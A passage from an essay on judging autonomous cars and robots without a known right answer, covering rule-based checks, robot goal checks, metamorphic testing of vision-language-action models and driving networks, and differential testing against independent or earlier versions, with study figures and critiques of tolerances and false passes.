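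Rules can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal traffic rules so that a program can search for conflicts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of adding a rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If the car in front braked at the same moment, the first car would have to accelerate and brake at once. Their own distance rule avoids such conflicts because it only limits how much a car may accelerate, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys all of them.

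A program can find a contradiction between rules, but people have to decide which rule should take priority. For example, Cruise's robotaxi was designed to get out of traffic after a side impact, which conflicted with the need to stay still while someone was underneath it.

Even rules that do not contradict one another can have unwanted effects. *SanDRA* (2025) uses formal rules to check the decisions of a large language model that drives a simulated car. With traffic rules added to the check, the car kept a safe distance more often, but it also made more emergency stops and covered less ground in dense traffic. An oracle that checked only whether the car kept a safe distance would miss both drawbacks.

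### Goal checks for robots

Household robots have no equivalent of traffic law. Instead, researchers usually judge them with goal checks, programs that read the positions of the objects and the robot and report whether the robot reached the end state of its task. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, examined goal checks for four tasks in a simulator:

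- Pick up an object: the robot must lift the right object by at least 0.02 m for five consecutive frames.
- Move one object near another: the first object must end up within 0.05 m of the second.
- Put one object on another: the first object must stay balanced on top.
- Put one object in another: the first object must be completely inside the second.

The thresholds make the verdict exact, but they are somewhat arbitrary. An object 4.9 cm from its target passes, while one 5.1 cm away fails. A robot that lifts a cup by 2 cm and drops it after the fifth frame still meets the first criterion. The checks also ignore most of what happens along the way, so a robot could knock over other objects on the table and still pass. The program can read exact positions in a simulator, but someone would have to measure them in a real kitchen.

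Valle and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA, on 500 scenes per task, for a total of 6,000 runs. Two engineers then watched videos of the runs that had passed the goal check and rated each as high, medium or low quality. Their agreement was 85% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and a third expert settled the disagreements. In the "move near" task, for example, a high rating required a smooth, direct movement, a successful first grasp and no collisions, while problems such as repeated collisions or more than two drops led to a low rating.

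Added up over the four tasks, the results were as follows:

| Model | Confirmed successes | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality | False passes (not in the other columns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 116 | 32 (28%) | 35 (30%) | 49 (42%) | 23 |
| π0 | 386 | 131 (34%) | 79 (20%) | 176 (46%) | 28 |
| SpatialVLA | 406 | 241 (59%) | 83 (20%) | 82 (20%) | 28 |
| All | 908 | 404 (44%) | 197 (22%) | 307 (34%) | 79 |

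π0 and SpatialVLA succeeded about equally often, but SpatialVLA had almost twice as many high-quality runs. In the "pick up" task, π0 succeeded 161 times and SpatialVLA 191 times, while the numbers of high-quality runs were 51 and 132. Someone who compared only success rates would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

The 79 false passes make up 8% of all runs that passed the goal check. All but two occurred in the "put in" and "put on" tasks. Some scenes began with the object already in the right place, so a robot could pass without doing anything. Of OpenVLA's 38 passes in these two tasks, 23 were false. A program could easily check the starting position as well, but the researchers found the problem only after people had watched the videos.

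The true number of false passes may be higher, because some outcomes that the engineers rated as low quality look like failures. For example, they rated a run as low quality if the robot dropped an object after lifting it and did not pick it up again, or if the object was not properly inside its container. They reviewed only runs that had passed, so the study cannot show how many of the roughly 5,000 failed runs were false alarms.

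The "move near" task shows how a goal check can leave out something important. The program measured only the distance between the objects, so a robot could tip an object over and still pass. The engineers rated such runs as low quality because an open water bottle, for example, could spill. The simulator already records each object's orientation, so a developer could add it to the check, but would first have to realise that orientation matters for some objects, such as bottles, though not for balls. Each correction improves the check, but the developer still doesn't know how many other omissions remain.

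Valle and colleagues also tried to score the robot's movements directly, for example by how smoothly its gripper moved. In many tasks, the engineers tended to give higher ratings when the movement was smoother. However, some robots that never moved, perhaps because the model had not found the object, also got good scores despite failing. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum amount of movement. The measure that best separated successes from failures was based on how steadily the gripper approached its target. A program must know where the target is to compute this measure, so it needs much of the same information as a goal check.

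### Who checks the rule?

Passing a rule-based test shows that certain measured quantities stayed within certain limits during that run. This evidence is useful because anyone can repeat the calculation, and people who disagree with the verdict can point to the number they would change. But to conclude that the system behaved acceptably, the tester also has to trust the rule, so someone has to check the rule too.

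People can make mistakes when they translate an intention into a formula. Menghi and Gaaloul list a satellite requirement that the maximum reaction torque, a turning force, must be equal to 0.015 newton metres. Their formula requires only that the torque never exceed this value. A satellite whose torque never exceeded a third of that value would satisfy the formula but not the written requirement. The engineers probably meant an upper limit, but someone has to ask them. Another requirement limits the satellite's angular velocity to 1.5 metres per second, and a program will compare the numbers even though metres per second is not a unit of angular velocity.

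People are not very good at finding such mistakes by reading the rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules in signal temporal logic for a simple grid-based game of capture the flag. Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and decided whether every plan that followed the rule would win the game. Each judged 30 cases, and on average they were right in 45% of them. Half of the rules in the full set were valid, so calling every rule valid would have scored about 50%.

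The participants tended to approve rules. They judged valid rules correctly more often than incorrectly, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed their side to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Whether they saw a formula, an English version or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

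Only 13 of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods, and an engineer at work would have more time and better tools. Still, the rules were short and the game was much simpler than a street. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that people could understand formal rules of this kind, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

Testers can check a rule more reliably by applying it to runs that people have already judged and looking for disagreements. Valle and colleagues did this for runs that had passed and found the false passes. The rule then depends on the quality of those people's judgments, and it may still fail in situations unlike the ones they saw.

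## Can a comparison of related runs replace the right answer?

A comparison of related runs can show that a system went wrong even if nobody knows what it should have done, but it cannot confirm that the system acted correctly. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this method in a 1998 technical report and called it metamorphic testing. The tester runs the system, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Unlike a goal check, a metamorphic relation does not require a description of the task's end state, but the tester has to be sure that the relation is true.

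### From sines to robot arms

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSpace*, illustrate the method with the rule sin(π − x) = sin x, which in degrees is sin(180° − x) = sin x. Weyuker's check for sin 42° would pass a program that answered 0.68, although the true value is about 0.6691. A metamorphic test of the same program has four steps:

1. Source run: the tester enters 42°, and the program answers 0.68.
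2. Changed input: the tester subtracts 42° from 180° and gets 138°.
3. Follow-up run: the tester enters 138°, and the program answers, say, 0.6691.
4. Comparison: the two answers should be equal but are not, so at least one of them is wrong.

The test does not show which answer is wrong, and it passes if the program answers 0.68 both times, as it would if it made every sine 1.6% too large. To catch this error, the tester can add another relation, sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³ x. If sin 42° were 0.68, sin 126° would have to be 3 × 0.68 − 4 × 0.68³ ≈ 0.782, but this program answers about 0.822.

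More generally, a program that multiplies every sine by a constant c satisfies the second relation at all angles only if c = c³, which means that c is 1, −1 or 0. The relation therefore exposes every wrong scale except −1, which reverses every sign, and 0, which makes every answer 0. To rule out those two, the tester still needs one right answer, such as sin 90° = 1.

The same steps apply to a robot arm. In the source run, the tester tells the robot to "pick the apple" and records the path of its gripper. The tester then puts the robot and the apple back in their starting positions and changes the instruction to "grab the apple", which means the same. In the follow-up run, the gripper should take roughly the same path.

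To define "roughly", the tester has to measure the distance between the two paths and choose a tolerance. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but without turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

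Suppose the gripper moves 30 cm in a straight line in the source run, and in the follow-up run it swings out by up to 15 cm on the way to the same point. The distance is 15 cm, which violates a tolerance of 10 cm but not one of 20 cm. The measure ignores timing because the person and the dog can walk at any speed. A gripper that followed the same path three times as fast would have a distance of zero, although it would hit anything in its way much harder.

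### Early tests of driving software

*DeepTest* (2017) applied metamorphic relations to three neural networks from a public self-driving competition. Each network turned camera images into a steering angle. The researchers blurred, rotated or brightened the images, or added fog or rain, and compared the resulting angles with the originals. The simplest relation, which requires the angles to be identical, would cause many false alarms because a car can safely steer a little differently, while a very permissive relation would cause many false passes.

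As a compromise, they used this relation:

(human angle − network's angle for the changed image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on the original images

The human angle is the steering label for the original image, and λ is a number that the tester chooses. The relation thus depends on a person's answer for each original image, so it does not entirely avoid the need for an oracle. The number of violations also depends strongly on λ:

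| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

The researchers chose λ = 5, which gave 5,519 violations. A search that combined several changes added 820, for a total of 6,339. The researchers checked these by hand and classed 130, about 2%, as false alarms. They acknowledge that this check was subjective, and they were judging their own tool. One network accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations, so the high count may reflect one weakness rather than thousands of separate faults.

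The counts for simple changes exclude any kind of change that shifted the average error by more than 0.03. This filter removes large rotations, which may change the right steering angle. It would also remove a change that left the right angle the same but caused the networks to make large errors, which is what a tester would want to find.

In early 2018, researchers tested the part of Baidu's Apollo software that finds obstacles in laser scans. Apollo first discards all points outside the area where the car can drive, so extra points there should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. An insect 100 metres away, for example, should not hide a pedestrian in front of the car. The researchers added random points outside the driving area of recorded scans, which normally have more than 100,000 points each, and counted the obstacles before and after. Apollo found fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000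 comparisons with 10 extra points, 121 with 100 points, and 335 with 1,000 points.

The test compared only the number of obstacles. If Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian but reported a non-existent obstacle elsewhere, the pair of runs passed, so the true number of violations may be higher. A violation also does not prove that Apollo missed something real, because the obstacle that disappeared may have been a false detection in the source run.

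The researchers reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. In the video police released, the car did not appear to slow down or change course. Baidu's team confirmed the Apollo fault the day after the crash. The researchers had no access to Uber's software, and their test does not explain the crash. The Uber car had the same type of laser sensor as Apollo, but the fault was in how Apollo interpreted the scans, not in the sensor.

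Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used relations between runs to separate real failures from false alarms raised by a collision check. They ran Apollo in a simulator with deliberately unrealistic scenes in which obstacles appeared and disappeared. A car may hit such an obstacle because no driver could have avoided it, so a collision alone does not show a fault in Apollo. A tester can rerun the scene with a change that should make the collision avoidable, such as having the obstacle appear farther away, and see whether the car still hits it.

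Han and Zhou recorded a genuine-failure rate of 3.7%, and Baidu confirmed some of the failures. If the rate is a share of suspected failures, about 26 of every 27 were false alarms. If it is a share of all runs, we cannot work out from it how common false alarms were. Either way, Han and Zhou needed a further test before they could treat an alarm as a fault.

### Five relations for robot arms

Valle and colleagues tested five vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1. They used two simulated robots and the same four tasks and goal checks as the 2025 study in which engineers rated robots' movements. Three of their relations require the path to stay within the tolerance:

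- Synonym: the tester replaces the verb in the instruction with another that means the same.
- Extra object: the tester adds an object that the robot does not need.
- Brightness: the tester makes the scene slightly lighter or darker.

The other two require the path to change:

- Negation: after "don't pick the apple", the path must differ from the original by at least a minimum distance. The robot may also stay still.
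- Moved target: if the tester moves the target by a distance s, the distance between the paths must lie between αs and βs. If α were 0.5 and β were 2, moving an apple by 20 cm would have to change the path by 10 to 40 cm.

None of these relations depends on a particular task, so testers can reuse them for new instructions. With goal checks, someone has to define a new end state for each task.

The study started from 1,864 source runs, all of which had passed the goal check. Each had five follow-up runs, one for each relation, which made 9,320 in total. All of this took about 61 hours of computing time. The researchers also ran the goal check on every follow-up run, so a run could fail either test or both. The table adds two percentages calculated from their counts:

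| Tolerance | Goal check only | Relation only | Both | Runs that violated a relation | Violations that also failed the goal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1 m) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 77% | 51% |
| Medium (0.2 m) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 48% | 56% |
| Loose (0.3 m) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 25% | 62% |

The paper prints the 882 as 8882, but its total of 5,177 failures at the loose tolerance implies 882.

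At the strict tolerance, the relations flagged more than 3,500 apparent failures that the goal check missed, but the totals do not show how often the robots misbehaved. The researchers chose the tolerances from the distances they had measured. About 20% of the distances were below 0.1 m, half were below 0.2 m and about 80% were below 0.3 m. For a relation that requires the path to stay the same, this choice largely fixes the violation rate in advance at about 80%, 50% and 20%, whether the robots are good or bad. The actual rates for all five relations were close to these. The researchers also inspected paths with experts and adjusted the tolerances by hand, but this did not solve the problem. The violations are more useful for finding the runs that deviated most.

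A better starting point would be to repeat the source run several times unchanged. The differences between these runs would show how much the robot's path normally varies, and the tester could set the tolerance just above that.

Valle and colleagues describe a violation as only a potential fault. Of all follow-up runs, 46% failed the goal check, compared with 51% of those that violated a relation at the strict tolerance and 62% at the loose one. Runs with a violation were therefore only somewhat more likely to have failed the task. This is not a decisive objection to the relations, because they are meant to catch faults that a goal check ignores.

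Some evidence suggests that the relations and the goal check find different kinds of failure. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half flagged by the goal check and half by the relations, and described why the robot had failed. The goal check mostly found unfinished tasks and steps in the wrong order. The relations more often revealed roundabout paths, unsteady movements and collisions. However, the experts were not asked to judge whether each case was really a failure, so the study does not give a false-alarm rate.

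The quality of the source runs matters too. There were 116 source runs from OpenVLA, 386 from π0 and 406 from SpatialVLA, the same as each model's number of confirmed successes in the 2025 study. Engineers had rated a third of those successes as low quality. If these are the same runs, many comparisons started from a low-quality run, and a robot could violate a relation by moving better in the second run.

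### Do people agree that violations are unsafe?

*DeepTest* mainly required steering to stay about the same. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) lets testers write rules that require a particular change. One rule requires the car to slow by at least 30% when the tester adds a pedestrian at the side of the road. The researchers used seven such rules to make 3,846 new images from 942 originals. The three driving models they tested violated the rules on 2,184, 1,314 and 941 of the new images. Sixty-four drivers judged the violations and considered most of them meaningful.

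Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, also asked drivers about pairs that had not violated a relation, so their study can reveal false passes. Their program uses large language models to turn traffic rules into relations and AI image tools to edit recorded driving videos, for example by adding a red light. Six driving models then predict speed and steering. The researchers showed 118 pairs of original and edited videos to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the predicted motion was reasonable after the change. As shares of all cases, the results were:

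| | Drivers considered the motion unreasonable | Drivers considered the motion reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| No violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers and the relations agreed in 66.2% of cases. With these totals, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Liang and colleagues call the 14.8% and the 19% the false positive and false negative rates, but an oracle's user needs to know how often each verdict is wrong. By the drivers' judgment, about a third of the reported violations and about a third of the passes were wrong.

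In one false pass, the program added a red light and the car slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. In one false alarm, the program added snow and the car kept its speed, which the drivers considered safe. Flaws in the relations may not explain every disagreement, because the drivers' agreement with one another was also low, at 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

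### Answers that are consistent but wrong

A system can make the same mistake in both runs and still satisfy the relation. Cruise's robotaxi might have pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it in both dry and wet weather. It would then have passed a test that required the same manoeuvre in both conditions.

Xu and colleagues give an idea of how often this happens, although they tested answers to questions rather than movements. They showed pictures from recorded runs of simulated household robots, robot arms and drones to six vision-language models, which take images with text and answer in text. The questions were about directions, distances and sizes, and the researchers checked the answers against six relations:

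- Symmetry: if the lamp is east of the table, the table must be west of the lamp, and the distance must be the same both ways.
- Transitivity: if moving from A to B means going east and from B to C means going north, then C must be north-east of A.
- Contradiction: an object cannot be both east and west of another.
- Triangle inequality: if A is three steps from B and B is two steps from C, A cannot be more than five steps from C.
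- Size and depth: an object that is twice as far away should look half as tall.
- Size ratio: the real sizes of two objects should keep the same ratio from one picture to the next.

Each model received 30,300 test cases, and together the models produced about 90,000 violations. On a scale where 1 means no violations, their average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. Five people who answered a tenth of the cases averaged 0.96. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may score differently.

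The last two relations need a tolerance, which the researchers based on the precision of the five people so that it wouldn't depend on the models being tested. The choice of tolerance also affected the results less than in the robot-arm study. When the researchers loosened the tolerance for size and depth by half, GPT-4o's score on this relation rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

To see what the method missed, Xu and colleagues applied it and five existing benchmarks to the same recorded runs. Independent reviewers judged that 1,080 of the detected errors could affect a robot's task. The metamorphic relations had found 988 of these. The other 92 (8.5%) were answers that satisfied the relations but were factually wrong. For example, a model might say that A is to the left of B and B is to the right of A when the reverse is true. The real share of missed errors is probably higher, because the 1,080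 include only errors that at least one of the six methods found.

More relations can expose more of these errors, as the second sine relation did. But some wrong answers satisfy every relation the tester has thought of, and only an independent fact about the scene can reveal those.

### Relations that are false in the world

The rule about sines holds for every angle, but most relations for robots and cars have exceptions. Liang and colleagues report two from their own program. One relation required a car to slow down after the program added a 50 km/h speed limit sign, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 30 km/h. Another required a car to keep its current speed after the program added a green light, but a stationary car should start moving. The program is designed to avoid such cases by choosing only videos that suit the relation, but it has to interpret the scene correctly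 to do so, which is part of what is difficult for the driving system itself.

The extra-object relation for robot arms has a similar weakness. Valle and colleagues describe the added object as far from the target, but they place it 10 cm away. A careful robot might reasonably take a wider path around an object that close to the apple it is about to grasp. At the loose tolerance, this relation had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the totals do not show how many of the violations were sensible detours.

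A change can also alter more than the tester intended. When Liang and colleagues added pedestrians to one video, the image tool also removed some trees. Fewer than half of their program's edited videos passed its own automatic checks, mostly because the intended change was not properly visible. Even if the edit is perfect, the tester may have to correct other parts of the test. For example, if the tester changes the instruction to "don't pick the apple" but the goal check still requires a lifted apple, the test will report a robot that obeys as a failure.

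Symmetry in space looks like a safer basis for a relation. *RoboDx* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in robot software, requires that when a tester shifts and rotates a whole mission in the plane, the robot's path shifts and rotates the same way. This relation is strong in an empty simulated space but weaker outdoors, because the tester can't rotate the wind or the sun along with the mission.

A group at the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland encountered this problem with simulated drones. They rotated all the objects in a scene but not the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The two scenes were not equivalent, so strictly speaking the relation was false. The violation still led the researchers to a real weakness in the drone's vision system, which they fixed with a sensor less sensitive to light. Their tests also exposed a fault in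 the obstacle-avoidance software that made the drone crash.

Other drone tests have also helped find faults. In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, Adigun and Eisele (2022) used one relation for a single drone and another for several drones, and found weaknesses in both the avoidance method and its implementation. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes another set of relations for a very small drone, also in simulation. A relation with exceptions can thus help developers decide where to look, but it is less suitable as an automatic verdict because someone has to determine whether the system or the relation was wrong in each violation.

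### Pairs of runs on physical machines

Barr and colleagues' definition of a metamorphic relation includes a reliable reset before each run, which can be hard to achieve in the physical world. All the metamorphic tests described above avoid this difficulty by using recorded data or a simulator. Because recorded data do not respond to the system's decisions, the Apollo test showed only that an obstacle could disappear from the software's results, not that a car would have hit it. In a simulator, the tester can also see the consequences of those decisions, provided that the simulator models them realistically.

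*Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a 2026 survey of software testing in robotics, describes tests on real robots as more realistic than simulation but slower, more expensive and harder to reproduce. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) ran 60 such tests on a small rover that followed a taped track by camera. In each test, they added noise to parts of the camera image. This resembles a metamorphic test, since a small change to the image should not make the rover leave the track. But they judged each run by whether the rover left the track, not by comparing its path with that of a run without added noise.

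Before each run, someone had to set up and reset the rover and check its condition. Sohail and colleagues recharged the battery whenever it fell below 12 volts, and after each recharge the rover had to complete two normal laps before testing resumed. These precautions made it less likely that the effects of a weak battery would be mistaken for effects of the noise. But they ran each test on the rover only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between repetitions.

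A full metamorphic test would need at least two comparable runs each time, and more if the tester wanted to measure normal variation. If each run took five minutes to prepare, the 9,320 follow-up runs of the robot-arm study would require about 777 hours of preparation. This is feasible for a company with several robots, and a smaller sample would take much less time. The objects would also have to be undamaged after the source run. If the robot crushes an apple in the source run, the follow-up run needs a new apple, which will have a slightly different shape and weight.

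Testers cannot reset conditions on a public street, so they can only search driving records for two situations that happened to be similar, such as the same junction in sun and in rain. The traffic will also have been different, so if the car behaved differently, the records may not show whether the rain was the reason.

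## Can a second, independent system serve as the judge?

A second system can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right behaviour, but it cannot confirm that a behaviour was right, because two systems sometimes make the same mistake. In differential testing, testers give both systems the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of error. The second system can be built separately for the purpose, which Weyuker and Davis call a pseudo-oracle, or it can be one that already exists, such as a competitor's product or last month's version.

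### From compilers to cars

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described the method under that name. McKeeman's team at the computer company Digital tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. The team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. Good compilers rarely differ, but a computer can run millions of tests, and people only have to look at the differences. Before people looked at a test, another program shortened it from 500 or 600 lines to a few.

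Even compilers can give different outputs that are both correct. The C standard leaves the results of some operations open, so the team reran each suspicious program with extra checks and discarded it if it used such an operation. To ignore rounding differences, they printed only a few digits of decimal numbers. Most of the bugs they found were in the compilers they used for comparison, not in Digital's own.

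Driving leaves far more choices open than the C standard does. Two safe drivers may pass the same parked van at distances of 1 m and 1.5 m. A tester can allow for such differences with a tolerance, but a suitable tolerance for steering is hard to find. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s in directions one degree apart separate by about 35 cm every second, which could put one of them in the next lane. But if one car passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their steering differs widely and both may be safe.

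Tolerances work better when the system has a narrow task. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wings more lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a set delay. The crew can land safely without the system, so nobody has to work out during the flight which program was wrong. A driverless car has no fallback that is safe everywhere, since even stopping can be dangerous.

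Testers can also compare outcomes instead of movements. For example, they can check whether each car hit anything and how close it came to other people. Two safe routes around an obstacle then get the same verdict. But someone has to choose which outcomes count, which brings back the problems of written rules.

Two cars also don't receive the same input for long. Once they move differently, their cameras show different views, and a small, harmless difference at the start can lead to a large one later. Testers can keep the input identical by replaying a recording to both systems, but then neither system's decisions affect what happens next.

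### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, some engineers argued that two separately written programs could make testing much cheaper. Testers would run both on many cases and assume the output was correct whenever the programs agreed. This is reasonable if the programs fail independently, meaning that when one fails, the other is no more likely to fail. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

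The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests, each requiring 241 yes-or-no results. A program failed a test if it crashed or got any result wrong.

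The researchers used a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests, to decide which results were wrong. Their experiment therefore relied on a second system as its judge, and a mistake common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed. They point out that such a mistake would only have strengthened their conclusion.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of its tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

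Some pairs were much worse than this average. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, we would expect 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3 joint failures.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer has limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake. In their preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

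The experiment used short programs, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other problems. A joint failure is also not always a false pass, because a comparison would reveal the error if the two programs got different parts of the 241 results wrong. But the experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

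### How shared failures affect the verdict

Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million cases. If the second system shares half of the first's failures, they fail together once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times as often.

The table shows the results a tester would get from a million tests, assuming that correct outputs always match and that the systems give the same wrong output when they fail together.

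| | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (agreement) | 998,001 | 998,500 |
| One wrong (disagreement) | 1,998 | 1,000 |
| Both wrong (false pass) | 1 | 500 |

The tester sees only whether the outputs agree. The pair with shared failures looks better because it produces half as many disagreements, although it has 500 times as many false passes.

The tester also can't tell from the number of disagreements whether failures are shared. Two systems that each failed independently once in 2,000 cases would also disagree about 1,000 times, but they would probably have no false passes. The tester therefore needs another way to check the answers on which the systems agree.

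### Driving networks trained on the same data

Neural networks learn from data, so two of them can share mistakes even if different people built them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied differential testing to three networks that turn a road image into a steering angle. All three were variants of one Nvidia design, and the researchers trained them on the same public recordings of human driving.

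Their program starts with an image on which the networks agree. It calculates how small changes to the image would affect each network's output, then changes the image step by step to make one network's output differ from the others'. It also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. To keep the images realistic, the researchers restricted the changes, for example by allowing the program only to lighten or darken the whole image. In one case, a network correctly steered left in the original image but steered right in a slightly darker version, where it would have hit a guardrail.

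Starting from 2,000 images, the program found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. The search works well, but these counts don't measure how often the networks would disagree on ordinary roads, because the program deliberately changed the images to produce disagreements. Pei and colleagues add that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality, since many can have the same cause.

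DeepXplore acknowledges that its method cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. It considers this unlikely in practice because most networks are "independently constructed and trained". But its three driving networks had similar designs and the same training data. Knight and Leveson's students also worked independently, yet some of their programs failed on the same inputs. A search that returns only disagreements cannot show how many mistakes all the networks share.

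Another of their experiments suggests that disagreements are harder to find when two networks are more alike. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied how much the training data differed. The program needed an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement when 10,000 training images differed, and 616 when 100 differed. When only one differed, it found none within 1,000 steps. The experiment didn't measure how often both networks are wrong, but nearly identical networks will clearly be of little use as judges of each other.

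However, similar training does not always produce the same weaknesses. In the *DeepTest* study, one of the three networks from the same competition accounted for nearly all the violations in fog. Comparing it with either of the other two would probably have exposed many of its errors. Testers therefore have to measure how many weaknesses two driving systems share for each pair and each kind of situation.

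A second system may also make the same mistakes because it receives the same incomplete information. The lidar on Cruise's robotaxi detected only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact. Any other software relying on that data would have missed the same information, however independently its developers had worked. Software that made better use of the left-hand camera might have noticed her.

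Large language models have revived interest in building several versions of one program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that they have greatly reduced the cost, which used to be a major obstacle. But if one model writes all the versions, it could make the same mistake in each, so adding versions would not necessarily make them more independent.

### An earlier version as the judge

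The easiest second system to obtain is usually the previous version of the system being tested. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe how engineers at Google run two versions of a system on the same input to find problems that ordinary tests miss. For a driving system, this can reveal that an update meant to improve city driving has changed how the car behaves on the motorway.

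The comparison doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. McKeeman points out that when a new compiler replaces an old one, differential testing flags every result that differs, "correct or not". In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) combine the comparison with metamorphic relations to judge whether a change is an improvement. They compared the driving system InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional data, testing both in the simulator CARLA.

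Their program creates a traffic scene and a changed copy of it, for example with rain and a pedestrian on the crosswalk. It runs both versions of InterFuser in both scenes and measures how far each version violates a relation, such as one requiring the car to slow down. The score for the pair of scenes is

|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|,

where E is the size of a version's violation after subtracting a tolerance. A negative E means that the version stayed within the tolerance, so it counts as zero.

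Suppose that the relation requires the car's speed to stay the same and that the tolerance is 0.5 m/s. The table shows four possible results:

| Old version's speed change | New version's speed change | E_old | E_new | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.7 m/s | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | The update made it worse |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 | The update made it better |
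| 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Both satisfy the relation |
| 1.7 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | Both violate it equally |

The score treats improvements and deteriorations alike, so a tester has to look at each version's violation separately to tell which one occurred. The tester also has to do this to find old faults, because the score can be zero even when both versions have a fault, as in the last row.

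The simulator did not always give the same result for the same test. If a violation was larger than 0.2, the researchers ran the test twice more and used the median of the three results. Without such repetitions, a tester could mistake random variation for an effect of the update.

The search found pairs of scenes with an average score of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random tests. This shows that the search is good at finding large differences, not that retraining made InterFuser worse. In one of the patterns the researchers extracted, the retrained version did moderately better on average. This pattern covered 5.74% of the differences and describes situations where vehicles to the car's left travelled at fairly consistent speeds and static obstacles ahead were directly in front of the car or to its right. "Better" here means only that the version violated the relations less, and a car that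 brakes more than necessary can satisfy a relation that requires it to slow down.

Cruise's recall shows that a comparison with earlier versions can miss a fault they share. The recall covered software from two years, so two successive versions from that period would probably both have pulled over after a side impact, and comparing them would have revealed no problem. A corrected version that stayed still would have differed from all of them, and that difference would have been a sign that the correction worked.

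Small changes can also add up. If each update lets a car pass cyclists 5 cm closer, a tester who allows a difference of 10 cm between successive versions will accept every update, but after ten updates the car will pass 50 cm closer than before. Testers can detect this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as long as the older one left enough room.

### What agreement and disagreement establish

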